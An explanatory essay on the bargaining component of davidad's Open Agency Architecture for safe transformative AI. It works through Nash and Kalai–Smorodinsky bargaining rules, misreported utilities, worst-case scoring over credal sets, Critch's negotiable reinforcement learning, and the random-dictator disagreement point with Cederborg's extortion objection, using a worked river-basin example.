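# Bargaining among stakeholders in davidad's Open Agency Architecture

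## The Open Agency Architecture and why it includes bargaining

The Open Agency Architecture is a plan for building very powerful AI without causing a catastrophe. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, described it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Under the plan, people and AI tools first write down, in a formal language, how the world works and what different parties want from it. A learning algorithm then searches for a way to act that serves those wants, and a checker proves bounds on the results. People switch the system on only after these steps, and only for a limited time. Because the parties will not all want the same thing, a component called the bargaining solver works out what each candidate plan is worth to each party and picks a compromise.

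According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, davidad co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter before joining ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He led a programme there that grew out of the plan for almost three years, until Nora Ammann took over, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). He labelled the 2022 post an early draft, and in March 2024 he added a note calling it largely outdated. The post describes the bargaining solver in only one sentence. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), by Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, gives a fuller account of the whole plan, and davidad proofread and partly wrote it, but readers still have to reconstruct much of how the bargain would work.

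The plan answers the question davidad had posed in *AI Neorealism* (2022) of how to build an AI that helps end the "acute risk period" ethically, without adding catastrophic risks worse than those the world already faces. The acute risk period is the time during which somebody could build an AI that does irrecoverable damage. The plan's name and many of its high-level ideas come from Eric Drexler, who argues in *The Open Agency Model* against handing consequential work to one opaque agent that both plans and acts. In Drexler's scheme, some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under budgets and schedules.

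### The components in order

Supplying clean water is one of davidad's examples of a job for such a system. Suppose two neighbouring countries and a water company want an AI to manage a river basin (a scenario invented for this report).

They would start with an agenda-setting system, which helps their representatives agree on what sorts of principles and outcomes to consider. AI services called modellers would then draft the world-model, a formal, human-readable description of how the world responds to an AI's actions, and people would review the drafts much as programmers review code. For the river basin, the world-model would cover rainfall, dams, farms and so on. Running it forward produces trajectories, which are sequences of world states and actions over time. Some modellers would specialise in producing trajectories that the current model allows but that a hydrologist would find very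 surprising, which is a good way to find the model's mistakes.

Where no single probability distribution has enough support, the plan uses a credal set, which is a set of distributions that it keeps under consideration. For example, the world-model might allow any probability between 10 and 30 per cent for a drought in the next ten years. The plan would then judge a policy only by what it achieves under the least favourable distribution in the set. davidad calls this approach infra-Bayesian, but he explains in a footnote that he mostly means credal sets, not the larger theory of that name.

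Elicitors are AI services that help each stakeholder (a person, group or institution whose preferences enter the bargain) state desiderata. A desideratum is a formal wish or constraint about trajectories, such as "no village goes without drinking water for more than a day". *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis of the later ARIA programme, gives a safety constraint in this form: the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. Some elicitors would search for trajectories that satisfy every recorded desideratum but that people would still hate.

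The architecture uses two version-control systems, similar to the ones programmers use for code. One tracks who has reviewed which part of the world-model, and where stakeholders defer to each other or agree to disagree. The other does the same for preferences. Because a desideratum refers to things in the world-model, it may need rewriting when the model changes. For example, if the modellers split "the river" into surface water and groundwater, every desideratum about the river needs another review.

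The next step is to search for a policy, a rule that tells the AI what to do given what it has observed and done so far. Model-based reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error inside the world-model, produces many policies for different weightings of the desiderata. One may favour irrigation, another flood safety. A verified simulator searches for ways each policy could go wrong and feeds these back into the training. AI heuristics can speed up this search but do not affect the correctness of its answer. The process should end with a proof that the desiderata hold with a probability inside a stated range.

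The bargaining solver comes in only at this stage. It computes the utility of every policy to every stakeholder. It then selects one policy, or a lottery over several, that leaves no possible Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one stakeholder better off and none worse off. If another available policy gave both countries more water without making the company worse off, the solver's choice would be a mistake.

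That choice is not final either, because stakeholders can still reject the policy that bargaining selected. In the review step, they get reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it. If they approve it, the top-level policy runs at a high level of abstraction and delegates the detailed work to short-lived policies with narrow tasks.

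How long the top-level policy would run is unsettled. In 2022 davidad suggested that the founding coalition might allow it some number of decades. Kolly and Segerie use a week as their example, and they describe davidad as optimistic about finding desiderata that keep people safe for a few weeks. The duration matters for bargaining because a government that can renegotiate after a week risks much less by accepting a poor compromise than one that must live with it for decades.

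The plan depends on several hypotheses that davidad states, including that people can build and understand a good enough world-model and that formal checking can scale to such policies. If any of them is false, he expects this to become clear before deployment, which would make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". In a 2023 comment he put the chance of the plan working in time at about 30 per cent.

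### Why bargain at all?

Kolly and Segerie mark the components they consider important with an asterisk, and the bargaining solver is not marked. That seems fair from an engineering standpoint, because modelling, training and proof could all proceed using the wishes of a single stakeholder, with no bargaining. davidad includes bargaining for moral and political reasons.

The moral reason for including bargaining comes from the last of thirteen problems in davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). He writes that "we are ethically obligated" to propose pivotal processes (courses of action big enough to end the acute risk period) that come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens, both by their own standards and by an impersonal measure of well-being. An AI strong enough to end the acute risk period would change the lives of billions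 of people who never asked for it, and ensuring that they benefit is about the least one could offer them. The qualifier "as close as possible" is sensible because someone on Earth may object to any possible change.

A more pragmatic argument for bargaining is that it makes it easier to form a coalition to build the system. In *AI Neorealism*, davidad's test for any AI strategy is whether it is a strong Pareto improvement over the default for a coalition able to implement it, roughly a weighted majority of the AI decision-makers who matter. He defines improvement by their actual preferences, assuming they are as well informed as is feasible. He thinks a strategy that fails this test needs unrealistic victories in governance. Bargaining helps a strategy pass this test. In an answer that Kolly and Segerie quote, davidad argues that decision-makers will find it easier to join a coalition than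 to race if there is a good account of how they will govern the result in a way that leaves everyone better off than the status quo. He adds that the argument works only if they believe that even the winner of a race faces a real chance of existential catastrophe.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that belief. Two equal rivals race for a prize worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, with a 20 per cent chance that the race ends in catastrophe, worth 0 to both. Each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from racing and would get 0.5 from a safe, even split, so both should prefer the bargain. But a front-runner that puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from racing. It will keep racing unless it is offered more than an even split or comes to believe that the risk of catastrophe is above about 29 per cent.

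The moral argument concerns all citizens, while the strategic one concerns only the decision-makers whose cooperation the plan requires. davidad wants both conditions to hold, but a deal that is a Pareto improvement for a few governments and AI companies could meet the strategic condition and still leave outsiders worse off.

His remaining reason is that the stakeholders, including engineers and governments, need to feel good about the project and cooperate day to day "without hiding their goals". If everyone had to agree on one specification before the work began, anyone with unusual aims would have a motive to hide them or to slip them in later. Accepting a separate specification from each party removes some of that pressure. It is less clear whether people would then report their goals accurately, because exaggerating what one wants is a common bargaining tactic.

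Bargaining also means the project doesn't have to find the one correct objective for a powerful AI. One of Kolly and Segerie's criticisms is that the plan uses a political bargain where other researchers seek a solution to outer alignment, the problem of specifying the right goal. That description is fair, but the criticism is less serious than it sounds if the bargain only needs to achieve something modest, as davidad thinks.

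### Why coarse preferences might be enough

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, and act on it. davidad's plan instead uses the wishes stakeholders can state now. It aims to prevent catastrophe and perhaps complete a few bounded tasks, and it leaves the full specification of human values for later.

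The claim that this can work is the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that there is some set of features of trajectories, understandable to humans, each of which scores zero at best and goes negative as things get worse. If all of them stay near zero, humanity very probably survives, and technology within the reach of science can keep them there. davidad expects a suitable property, which he calls Q, to lie somewhere in a very wide gap. *Safety First* (2024), a compilation of his statements, reproduces his way of putting it:

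> All Principles That Human CEV Would Endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't Kill Everyone

An AI that obeyed all of human ethics would satisfy Q, and an AI that satisfies Q does not kill everyone. Q can therefore be much simpler than ethics. davidad compares this to protecting people's hearing, which one can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding anything about music.

His favourite candidate for Q would require the AI not to break through the boundary between a living being and its surroundings. He hopes to formalise this boundary with Markov blankets, a statistical notion of the interface between a system and everything outside it. By davidad's own account, such an AI could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably could not cure their cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary. The plan would leave out a cure that nearly everybody wants in order to keep the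 specification manageable.

Coarseness mostly makes the bargain easier, because stakeholders who disagree about religion or taxation can still agree that nobody should die in an engineered pandemic. Kolly and Segerie explain that most desiderata would be prohibitions of this kind, and a few would describe the AI's task. Even so, they expect desiderata to conflict most of the time. Q may raise political disputes over resources. In a comment under the 2022 post, davidad suggested that it should also secure some minimum of good things, such as everyone having enough resources for at least their previous standard of living.

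### Are the safety constraints part of the bargain?

davidad never states whether the stakeholders fix the safety constraints before the solver runs, or whether the constraints are among the things they bargain over. His posts contain support for both.

Several remarks suggest that safety comes first. The 2023 list requires every plan that leaves the box to verifiably satisfy safety criteria, including respect for people's boundaries. In a comment there, davidad adds that the normative arguments all take place before or during the drafting of the specification. An earlier idea of his involves no bargaining. In an August 2022 tweet, quoted in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), he described a "night-watchman" AI whose utility is the minimum, over all citizens, of how far their boundaries stay intact and how far they have basic access to natural resources. Gains to other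 citizens therefore cannot make up for how badly the worst-off citizen fares.

Other passages suggest the opposite. The 2022 post has the solver compare policies "with varying tradeoffs between desiderata", without setting safety desiderata apart from the rest. The solution to the thirteenth problem begins by accepting differing models and specifications from all stakeholders, with no exception for safety. The proofs are also ambiguous, because a policy is safe only relative to a world-model. If the dam fails in an earthquake in one country's model but not in the other's, somebody must decide which model the proof has to cover. A credal set wide enough to include both would be the cautious choice, but davidad does not commit to it.

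It matters a great deal whether the safety constraints are set before the bargaining or negotiated as part of it. If they are set first, the solver chooses only among policies that already meet them, and no stakeholder can trade a little safety for a little more water. But people must then settle the most important choices, the content of Q and the size of the permitted risk, through ordinary negotiation, to which the solver's fairness does not apply. If the constraints are negotiable, the solver covers every choice, but a party that cares little about catastrophe can use that indifference to bargain for something it wants.

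Fixing the constraints first fits the rest of the plan better, since it is hard to see what purpose Deontic Sufficiency would serve if stakeholders could bargain Q away. Later documents do not settle the matter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals (2024) lists collective deliberation about safety specifications and "acceptable risk thresholds" as one open problem and bargaining over stakeholders' goals as another, but the two overlap because the bargaining problem also includes stakeholders' "risk tolerances".

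## How the bargaining solver would choose a policy

The bargaining solver must select an option with no possible Pareto improvement. There are usually many such options, including some that give one party everything, so the solver also needs a rule for choosing among them. davidad does not name one, and ARIA later asked researchers to propose algorithms for making this choice. Bargaining theory has several rules, but they can pick different options even in very small cases.

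### From wishes to a vote

Suppose the upstream country in the river basin has recorded two desiderata: no village runs out of drinking water, and farms can irrigate through August. In Kolly and Segerie's formal scheme, a value function gives each desideratum a score. Neither they nor davidad explain how to turn the scores into a single utility, but adding them is the obvious first approach. If the country gives drinking water 6 points and irrigation 4, and a policy secures the water in 95 per cent of simulated futures and the irrigation in half of them, the policy is worth 0.95 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.7 to that country. A sum ignores any interaction between the two desiderata, such as irrigation being useless to farmers who have already left because the wells ran dry.

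Once reinforcement learning has produced the candidate policies, the solver in effect fills in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each stakeholder. It then selects one policy or a lottery over several.

The stakeholders bargain over policies that already exist, rather than first negotiating one objective and then training an AI on it. In their criticisms, Kolly and Segerie describe a model "trained based on desiderata determined through negotiations", but their own walkthrough puts the bargain after the training. The order matters because a government can look at what a finished policy does to its farms and cities, whereas it is very hard to tell what a 45 per cent weight in an objective will lead to.

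For the final vote on deployment, davidad suggests a weighted majority or any other procedure that a weighted majority prefers. This protects minorities less than standard bargaining theory does, where every party can refuse a deal and so nobody ends up with less than they would have had without one. In a majority vote, stakeholders with 60 per cent of the votes can approve a policy that the other 40 per cent would have refused, so any protection for the minority has to come from the solver's rule.

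### Nash's rule and its rivals

The classic rule comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Write u_i for a policy's utility to stakeholder i, and d_i for what that stakeholder gets if the talks fail (the disagreement point, which is hard to set in practice). The rule is then:

maximise (u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2) × … × (u_n − d_n), with every u_i at least d_i

Nash treated the case of two parties. In the form that Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives for any number of parties, this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

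- Pareto optimality: the choice leaves no possible Pareto improvement.
- Symmetry: parties in interchangeable positions get equal gains. (Without this axiom, some parties can have more bargaining weight than others.)
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's utilities does not change the choice.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if options that nobody chose drop out, the choice stays the same.

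In a simplified example with invented numbers and no water company, the upstream country A and the downstream country B choose among four trained policies. Both get 0 if they fail to agree.

| Policy | Utility to A | Utility to B | Product | Sum | Sum if A's scale doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| S | 7 | 5.5 | 38.5 | 12.5 | 19.5 |
| Q | 5 | 8 | 40 | 13 | 18 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

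Nash's rule selects Q if lotteries are not allowed. A lottery between Q and S can raise the product slightly. If S has probability t and Q has probability 1 − t, the product is (5 + 2t)(8 − 2.5t), which peaks at t = 0.35. The solver would therefore draw Q with probability 65 per cent and S with probability 35 per cent, giving A 5.7 and B 7.125 on average.

Moving away from this point never raises one country's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. For instance, switching to S for certain would give A about 23 per cent more and B about 23 per cent less. Nash's proof builds on this property. Scale invariance permits dividing A's utilities by 5.7 and B's by 7.125, so that the chosen lottery is worth 1 to each country and no option is worth more than 2 in total. All the options then fit inside a larger symmetric set in which (1, 1) is the best equal outcome. Symmetry and Pareto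 optimality require choosing (1, 1) from the larger set, and independence of irrelevant alternatives preserves that choice when the extra options are removed.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Both countries could get at most 10 here, so they get about 6.33 each, from a lottery that picks S two-thirds of the time. A rule that maximises the sum of utilities would select Q.

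Choosing the policy with the largest sum of utilities makes the result depend on the scale each country uses, as the last column of the table shows. A could have written 20, 14, 10 and 0 instead of 10, 7, 5 and 0 without changing its preferences, because a country's choices don't reveal whether its points are bigger than its neighbour's. But doubling A's numbers moves the largest sum from Q to P, which leaves B with nothing. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky lotteries stay the same. This is a big advantage when nobody can compare utilities between people, but it also means that neither rule accounts for need. If A's farmers would starve under R while B would only lose some income under P, the two zeros still count the same in Nash's product. davidad's earlier night-watchman idea, which is based on the worst-off citizen, requires the comparison between people that Nash's rule avoids.

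Choosing between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky is harder, and the plan makes the choice more important because people can always train more policies. If training had not yet found S, Nash's rule would select Q and give B 8. Finding S would reduce that to 7.125, even though the two countries would only have gained an option, so B has a reason to hope that nobody looks for S. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the same discovery raises what both countries get from about 6.15 to 6.33. The weakness of Kalai–Smorodinsky is that removing R changes the result, even though neither rule uses R. The most B can hope for falls from 10 to 8, so B gets about 5.56 instead of 6.33. Under either rule, whoever decides which policies to train has some power over the bargain.

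The same four policies show why weights are awkward to negotiate over. An AI that maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities will pick Q for any weight on A between 29 and 55 per cent. At 56 per cent it switches to S, and at 65 per cent to P. Negotiators could therefore move A's weight from 30 to 50 per cent without changing the chosen policy.

In the 2022 post, davidad wants the solver to use randomness from a verifiable source such as drand, a public service that publishes random numbers anyone can check, but he does not explain why. The solver might use it to break ties, or to carry out a lottery like the 65–35 one, since neither country would trust a draw that the other could rig. If it is meant for lotteries, the stakeholders should vote before the draw, because a country that has just lost would have a reason to vote against the result.

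### Would stakeholders tell the truth?

Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences, but the solver would have only the preferences that stakeholders report. Scale invariance keeps a stakeholder from gaining by the crudest lie, multiplying all their scores by ten, but it doesn't protect against other lies.

In the example, B can gain by claiming that S is worth 3 to it instead of 5.5. S then looks worse than a lottery between P and Q, so the solver ignores it and selects Q for certain. B's true utility rises from 7.125 to 8, and A's falls from 5.7 to 5. The lie would be hard to catch because B still ranks the four policies in their true order and only exaggerates its dislike of a compromise.

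A can do the same by claiming that Q is worth 3 to it instead of 5. If both countries lie, the solver draws P with probability 2/7 and Q with probability 5/7, which is really worth about 6.43 to A and 5.71 to B. Drawing S with probability 5/7 and Q with probability 2/7 would have been worth exactly as much to A and about 6.21 to B. The solver's choice is therefore wasteful, even though it is Pareto-optimal according to the records. Kıbrıs (2002) warns of this possibility in general in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*.

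Crawford and Varian studied such lies in 1979. According to Kıbrıs's summary, they found that if everybody knows how the parties rank the outcomes, each party's best strategy under Nash's rule is to report the least concave utility function that fits its ranking, whatever the other party does. A concave utility function has diminishing returns, which makes its owner averse to risk, and Nash's rule gives less to risk-averse parties. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union bargains with a candidate country over the tariff that the candidate will charge on EU goods. If the EU is neutral about risk, a risk-averse candidate gets a tariff of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it reports honestly, and 0.5 when it pretends to be neutral too.

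Lying does not always spoil the outcome. In Crawford and Varian's model, parties who lie while dividing a single good end up with equal shares. For several goods, Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, modelled the reports as moves in a game between two parties. Kıbrıs extended this work to more parties and to public goods, and showed that if the parties report linear utilities and their true preferences meet a mild condition, they reach the outcome a competitive market would have produced. Without the condition, the result can fail for public goods even with two parties. This is a concern for the river basin, where one flood barrier may protect both countries. It is also unclear whether preferences about trajectories behave like preferences about goods in a market.

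### Whose worst case?

The utilities so far have been averages over possible futures. But the plan is to judge policies by the least favourable distribution in a credal set, and the least favourable distribution for one stakeholder may be the most favourable for another. davidad does not explain whether each stakeholder's utility would be calculated under its own least favourable distribution.

Suppose the probability of drought lies anywhere between 10 and 30 per cent, and a policy of storing water upstream is worth 10 to A in a drought and 4 otherwise, while it is worth 4 to B in a drought and 10 otherwise. A's worst case is a 10 per cent chance of drought, which makes the policy worth 4.6 to it. B's worst case is a 30 per cent chance, which makes it worth 8.2. A steady policy is worth 5 to A and 8.3 to B in any weather, so it is better for both countries when each is judged by its own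 worst case. But no single probability of drought would make both better off with the steady policy, and between about 17 and 28 per cent both would be worse off. The solver would reject the storage policy because of a Pareto improvement that does not exist under any distribution in the set.

Using one distribution for everybody avoids this, but someone has to choose that distribution. The solver could use the one that minimizes the Nash product. For the storage policy, this is a 10 per cent chance of drought, which is A's worst case and B's best, and storage then beats the steady policy by 43.2 to 41.5. So the choice of policy depends on how the solver picks distributions, which looks like a technical detail.

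Worst-case scoring also violates an assumption in Nash's argument, that a fifty-fifty lottery is worth the average of its two options. A fifty-fifty lottery between the storage policy and its mirror image, which is worth 4 to A in a drought and 10 otherwise, gives A an expected value of 7 in any weather. But the worst-case scores of the two policies are 4.6 and 8.2, which average 6.4. The solver would therefore have to score every lottery separately instead of averaging the scores it already has.

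### Stakeholders who disagree about the world

In the answer that Kolly and Segerie quote, davidad wants to collect "even differing world-models from multiple stakeholders". This seems tolerant and sensible, but *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that it has a strange consequence.

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this bet to an even split, even though neither cares about the colour itself. Critch proves that a robot which looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted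 sum of their expected utilities will always be worse than the bet for at least one of them.

Under the general theorem, a Pareto-optimal policy must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and must keep multiplying each party's weight by the probability its beliefs gave to what the AI has observed. Suppose A puts the chance of drought in any year at 10 per cent and B puts it at 30 per cent. Each drought then triples B's weight relative to A's. If their weights start equal, three droughts in a row leave B with 27 times A's weight, or about 96 per cent of the total. A would have accepted this beforehand because it gave three straight droughts only a one-in-a-thousand chance.

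A government seems unlikely to honour such a deal in the third year of a drought. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), which presents the same theorem, notes that the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. The moral case for the deal is doubtful too. The two countries' forecasts cannot both be right, and each expects to win the bet only because it thinks the other is mistaken. davidad wants improvements by an impersonal measure of well-being as well as by the parties' own standards, and a bet that leaves one country dry would probably fail the impersonal test.

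If the stakeholders do want such policies, Critch's mathematics gives a way to train them. Before each run, the developers toss a weighted coin to decide whose world-model to use. They reward the AI according to that party's utility and never tell it how the coin fell. The best policies for this mixed environment are the Pareto-optimal ones. Training every candidate in one compromise model would leave these bets out, so the solver would be choosing from a frontier that is not the true Pareto frontier by the stakeholders' own beliefs.

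The theorem applies only if the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from each other. Reviewing the world-model together might meet both conditions, since the plan's version control records where people have agreed to disagree. Until then, Critch suggests, one party might give up some of its weight in exchange for the other's information, such as rainfall records that only one country has. He also warns that parties may misreport their beliefs as well as their utilities.

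### How much of the frontier can training find?

The solver can only choose from the policies found in training. Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains an AI for several objectives at once. Its usual measure of success is hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that the discovered policies match or beat. In the four-policy example, this region has an area of 51 measured from the disagreement point, or 40 if training misses S.

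Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) point out in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that plain weighted sums tend to find only the corners of the frontier. They train a single network that takes a set of weights as input, and use a curved scoring function to reach the stretches between the corners. Their method had the best average hypervolume rank among recent methods on eight standard test tasks. The corners may be enough for the bargaining solver, because a lottery over corners can reach any point between them, at least when utilities are computed from ordinary averages.

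Ranking methods shows which did best but not how close it came to the true frontier. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, measure that distance on the simpler problems in a simulated city, where they can list every possible allocation of resources. On the larger problems they can only compare methods with each other. They also find that a network can have a high hypervolume while often returning a poor policy for a particular set of weights. These poor policies matter less to a solver that scores each finished policy and can discard the bad ones.

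Computing time is a more serious problem. *MO-Playground* (Janwani et al., 2026) reports that the AMOR method needed five days on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card to approximate a frontier with seven objectives. A bargain among many countries would have far more than seven, and the number of possible weightings grows very quickly as objectives are added. In steps of 10 per cent, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two objectives, 1,001 ways for five and 92,378 for ten.

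The solver might not need the whole frontier, though. An algorithm could train a policy under some set of weights, measure how much each stakeholder gains, give more weight to those who gain little, and repeat until Nash's product stops rising. Kubo and colleagues already adjust the weights similarly during training, for their own scoring function. This would probably take far less computation than mapping the frontier, but the bargaining would again happen during training, and the stakeholders would see one finished policy instead of several to choose from.

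## The outcome if no agreement is reached, and who takes part

The calculations so far assumed that the two countries are the only parties and that both get 0 if they fail to agree. The parties and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no agreement, must be specified before Nash's rule can be applied. The disagreement point matters because a party that would suffer badly without an agreement usually gets a worse deal.

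davidad's answer takes up part of one sentence in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*: "search for a Nash bargaining solution with respect to the random dictator policy". He adds that this balances fairness and Pareto-optimality. A random dictator is a procedure in which one stakeholder, drawn by lot, makes the choice for everyone. Nobody has to hold the draw. The solver only works out what each stakeholder could expect from it and uses those expected utilities as the disagreement point.

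In the river basin, country A would pick policy P if it were dictator, and B would pick R. Each policy is worth 10 to the country that picks it and 0 to the other, so a fair draw between the two is worth 5 to each country. If the solver instead picks S with probability s and Q otherwise, A gains 2s over the fair draw and B gains 3 − 2.5s. The product of these gains peaks at s = 0.6, so the solver would pick S with probability 60 per cent and Q with 40 per cent, which is worth 6.2 to A and 6.5 to B.

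This disagreement point has some attractions. Both countries have the same chance of winning the draw, and scale invariance still holds, since doubling A's utilities doubles its disagreement utility too. A draw between two extremes is wasteful enough that both countries will usually prefer some compromise.

A random default can even help people compare their positions when they measure utility on different scales. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) studies two agents bargaining over a common policy. In one of its examples, two Roman consuls consider how likely each of them is to be worse off under the random default, and they can compare these probabilities even if they can't compare their utilities.

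### How much the default matters

The same four policies give very different results under different defaults (the last two rows use invented numbers):

| If the talks fail | Worth to A, B | The solver picks | Result for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries get nothing | 0, 0 | 35% S, 65% Q | 5.7, 7.125 |
| A random dictator chooses | 5, 5 | 60% S, 40% Q | 6.2, 6.5 |
| A builds a dam that harms B | 0, −4 | S | 7, 5.5 |
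| Each country manages its own half of the river | 6.5, 6.5 | No deal | 6.5, 6.5 |

There is no deal in the last row because any lottery that gives A 6.5 leaves B with at most about 6.1.

Researchers ran into the same problem when they added Nash's rule to a model of a moral parliament, in which different worldviews bargain over a budget. One of them had the impression that the results were very sensitive to the default, and that plausible defaults often left no real bargains. When the default gave each worldview its own share of the budget, every worldview preferred its share to any compromise. A neutral default of zero did produce compromises, but many of the worldviews would have preferred their share.

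Threats are another difficulty. In the row with the dam, A doesn't want to build the dam, but being able to threaten to build it raises A's result from 5.7 to 7. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes bargaining in which each player chooses a fallback strategy and the two strategies together set the disagreement point. That gives each player a reason to choose fallbacks that hurt the other. Diffractor suggests some kinder fallbacks but treats the problem as open.

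A random dictator removes the reward for threatening to build the dam, because the disagreement point then depends only on what each country would have the AI do. But some people might want the AI to do terrible things.

### Extortion by a few fanatics

In an April 2024 comment under davidad's post, Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, objected to the random dictator. He argued that a tiny number of people who want heretics punished could dominate the negotiation.

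He had already made this argument against Parliamentarian CEV in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). In that version of Yudkowsky's proposal, delegates for billions of people negotiate and vote on what the AI should do. They must negotiate as if a lottery among the votes would decide the result, although it won't. Nick Bostrom had suggested this kind of parliament in 2009 for a different purpose, and a 2016 entry on the website Arbital applied it to CEV.

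Suppose a few fanatics think that everyone else is a heretic whom the AI should hurt as much as possible. Their delegates really do want the maximum punishment, and will vote for it unless they are offered a better deal. The other delegates have to treat those votes as a real chance of disaster, so they agree to vote for a lesser punishment if the fanatics' delegates will do the same. The lesser punishment can still be horrific, as long as the AI can come up with something far worse.

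Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. In his example, 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 per cent, a random dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would rather hand over the entire future than have a dictator chosen at random. Yudkowsky concluded that this was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the baseline.

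But handing over everything is the most the fanatics could demand, and Nash's rule would give them much less. Each person contributes one factor to the product, so 99 factors in every 100 belong to people who want heaven. If the fanatics value controlling all the resources as much as they value hell, and everyone's utility rises in proportion to the share their side controls, Nash's rule gives the fanatics 2 per cent of the resources.

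But their share grows with the threat. It reaches 11 per cent if hell is 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, and 100 per cent if hell is 9,900 times as bad. Cederborg's objection therefore applies to Nash's rule, but only when the threat is more extreme than Yudkowsky's arithmetic suggests.

One commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* objected that this is just a Pascal's mugging, in which an unlikely but enormous threat outweighs every other consideration. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, the maximum punishment is hardly worse than the lesser one, and the threat loses its force. The figures above partly support this, since a limit of 100 holds the fanatics to 2 per cent. Cederborg answered that the same problem appears in other examples without such extremes, including one in which half of the heretics are "mild" and would convert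 as part of a settlement. A later reviewer of the post thought that five people, some cake and one sadist would be enough to produce a bad outcome.

### davidad's clarification

davidad replied that he had meant something narrower. The dictator may only choose among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence. Torturing heretics would make them worse off than they would be in that world, so no dictator could choose it.

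Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* studies a very similar procedure. Each player has an equal chance of becoming dictator, but the dictator must leave the other players willing to take part (their participation constraint). Salamanca builds a whole bargaining solution on this idea for parties with private information, while davidad needs it only for the disagreement point.

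The clarification works very well against extortion. If a world without superintelligence is worth 0 to everyone, a fanatic who wins the draw can take all the resources but can't reduce anyone's utility below 0. The draw is then worth 0.99 to everyone else, and Nash's rule leaves the fanatics with 1 per cent of the resources, however bad a world they wanted to build.

The clarification makes little difference to the two countries. If the world without superintelligence were worth 2 to each of them instead of 0, whichever country was dictator would have to leave the other with at least 2. The final result would be about 6.19 for A and 6.52 for B, almost the same as before. But the clarification may make threats useful again, because a country that can damage its neighbour in the world without superintelligence lowers the minimum that a dictator must leave that neighbour.

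### When no Pareto improvement exists

Cederborg agreed that the clarified proposal was importantly different, but argued that it would leave no outcomes to choose from. He imagined two men, Gregg and Jeff, who are both committed to punishing heretics but disagree about who the heretics are. Everyone on Earth is a heretic according to at least one of them. Any outcome that improves anyone's life is therefore worse for Gregg or for Jeff, so it is not a Pareto improvement.

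The logic is right, and the same deadlock can arise without religious hatred. Suppose a fishing community, C, joins the river-basin talks and would lose 1 under each of the four policies. Every policy and every lottery over them makes C worse off, so the only permitted choice is to do nothing. Under the random dictator as Cederborg first understood it, C would have no such veto. Each party would be dictator with probability one-third, and A would pick P, B would pick R and C would pick doing nothing. Nash's rule would then give a probability of about 62 per cent to deploying a mixture of S and Q, and the rest to doing nothing.

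People can probably solve C's problem by training a fifth policy that compensates the fishermen. Gregg and Jeff are harder to deal with. Cederborg says his argument requires them to refuse any compensation, even more influence over the far future. People that rigid must be rare, but two are enough to block an agreement if everyone has a veto.

Things hardly improve if the two men are willing to trade. Suppose everyone values money, but Gregg and Jeff each lose as much when a heretic gets £1 as they gain from getting £1 themselves. They regard each other as heretics, so paying Gregg hurts Jeff, and no policy can benefit anyone else without leaving one of them worse off. If each loses only 50p when a heretic gets £1, a deal is possible, but it must give the two of them at least as much money as everyone else put together. Even if each loses only 1p, together they must get about 1 per cent of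 what everyone else gets, which is absurd for two people out of eight billion.

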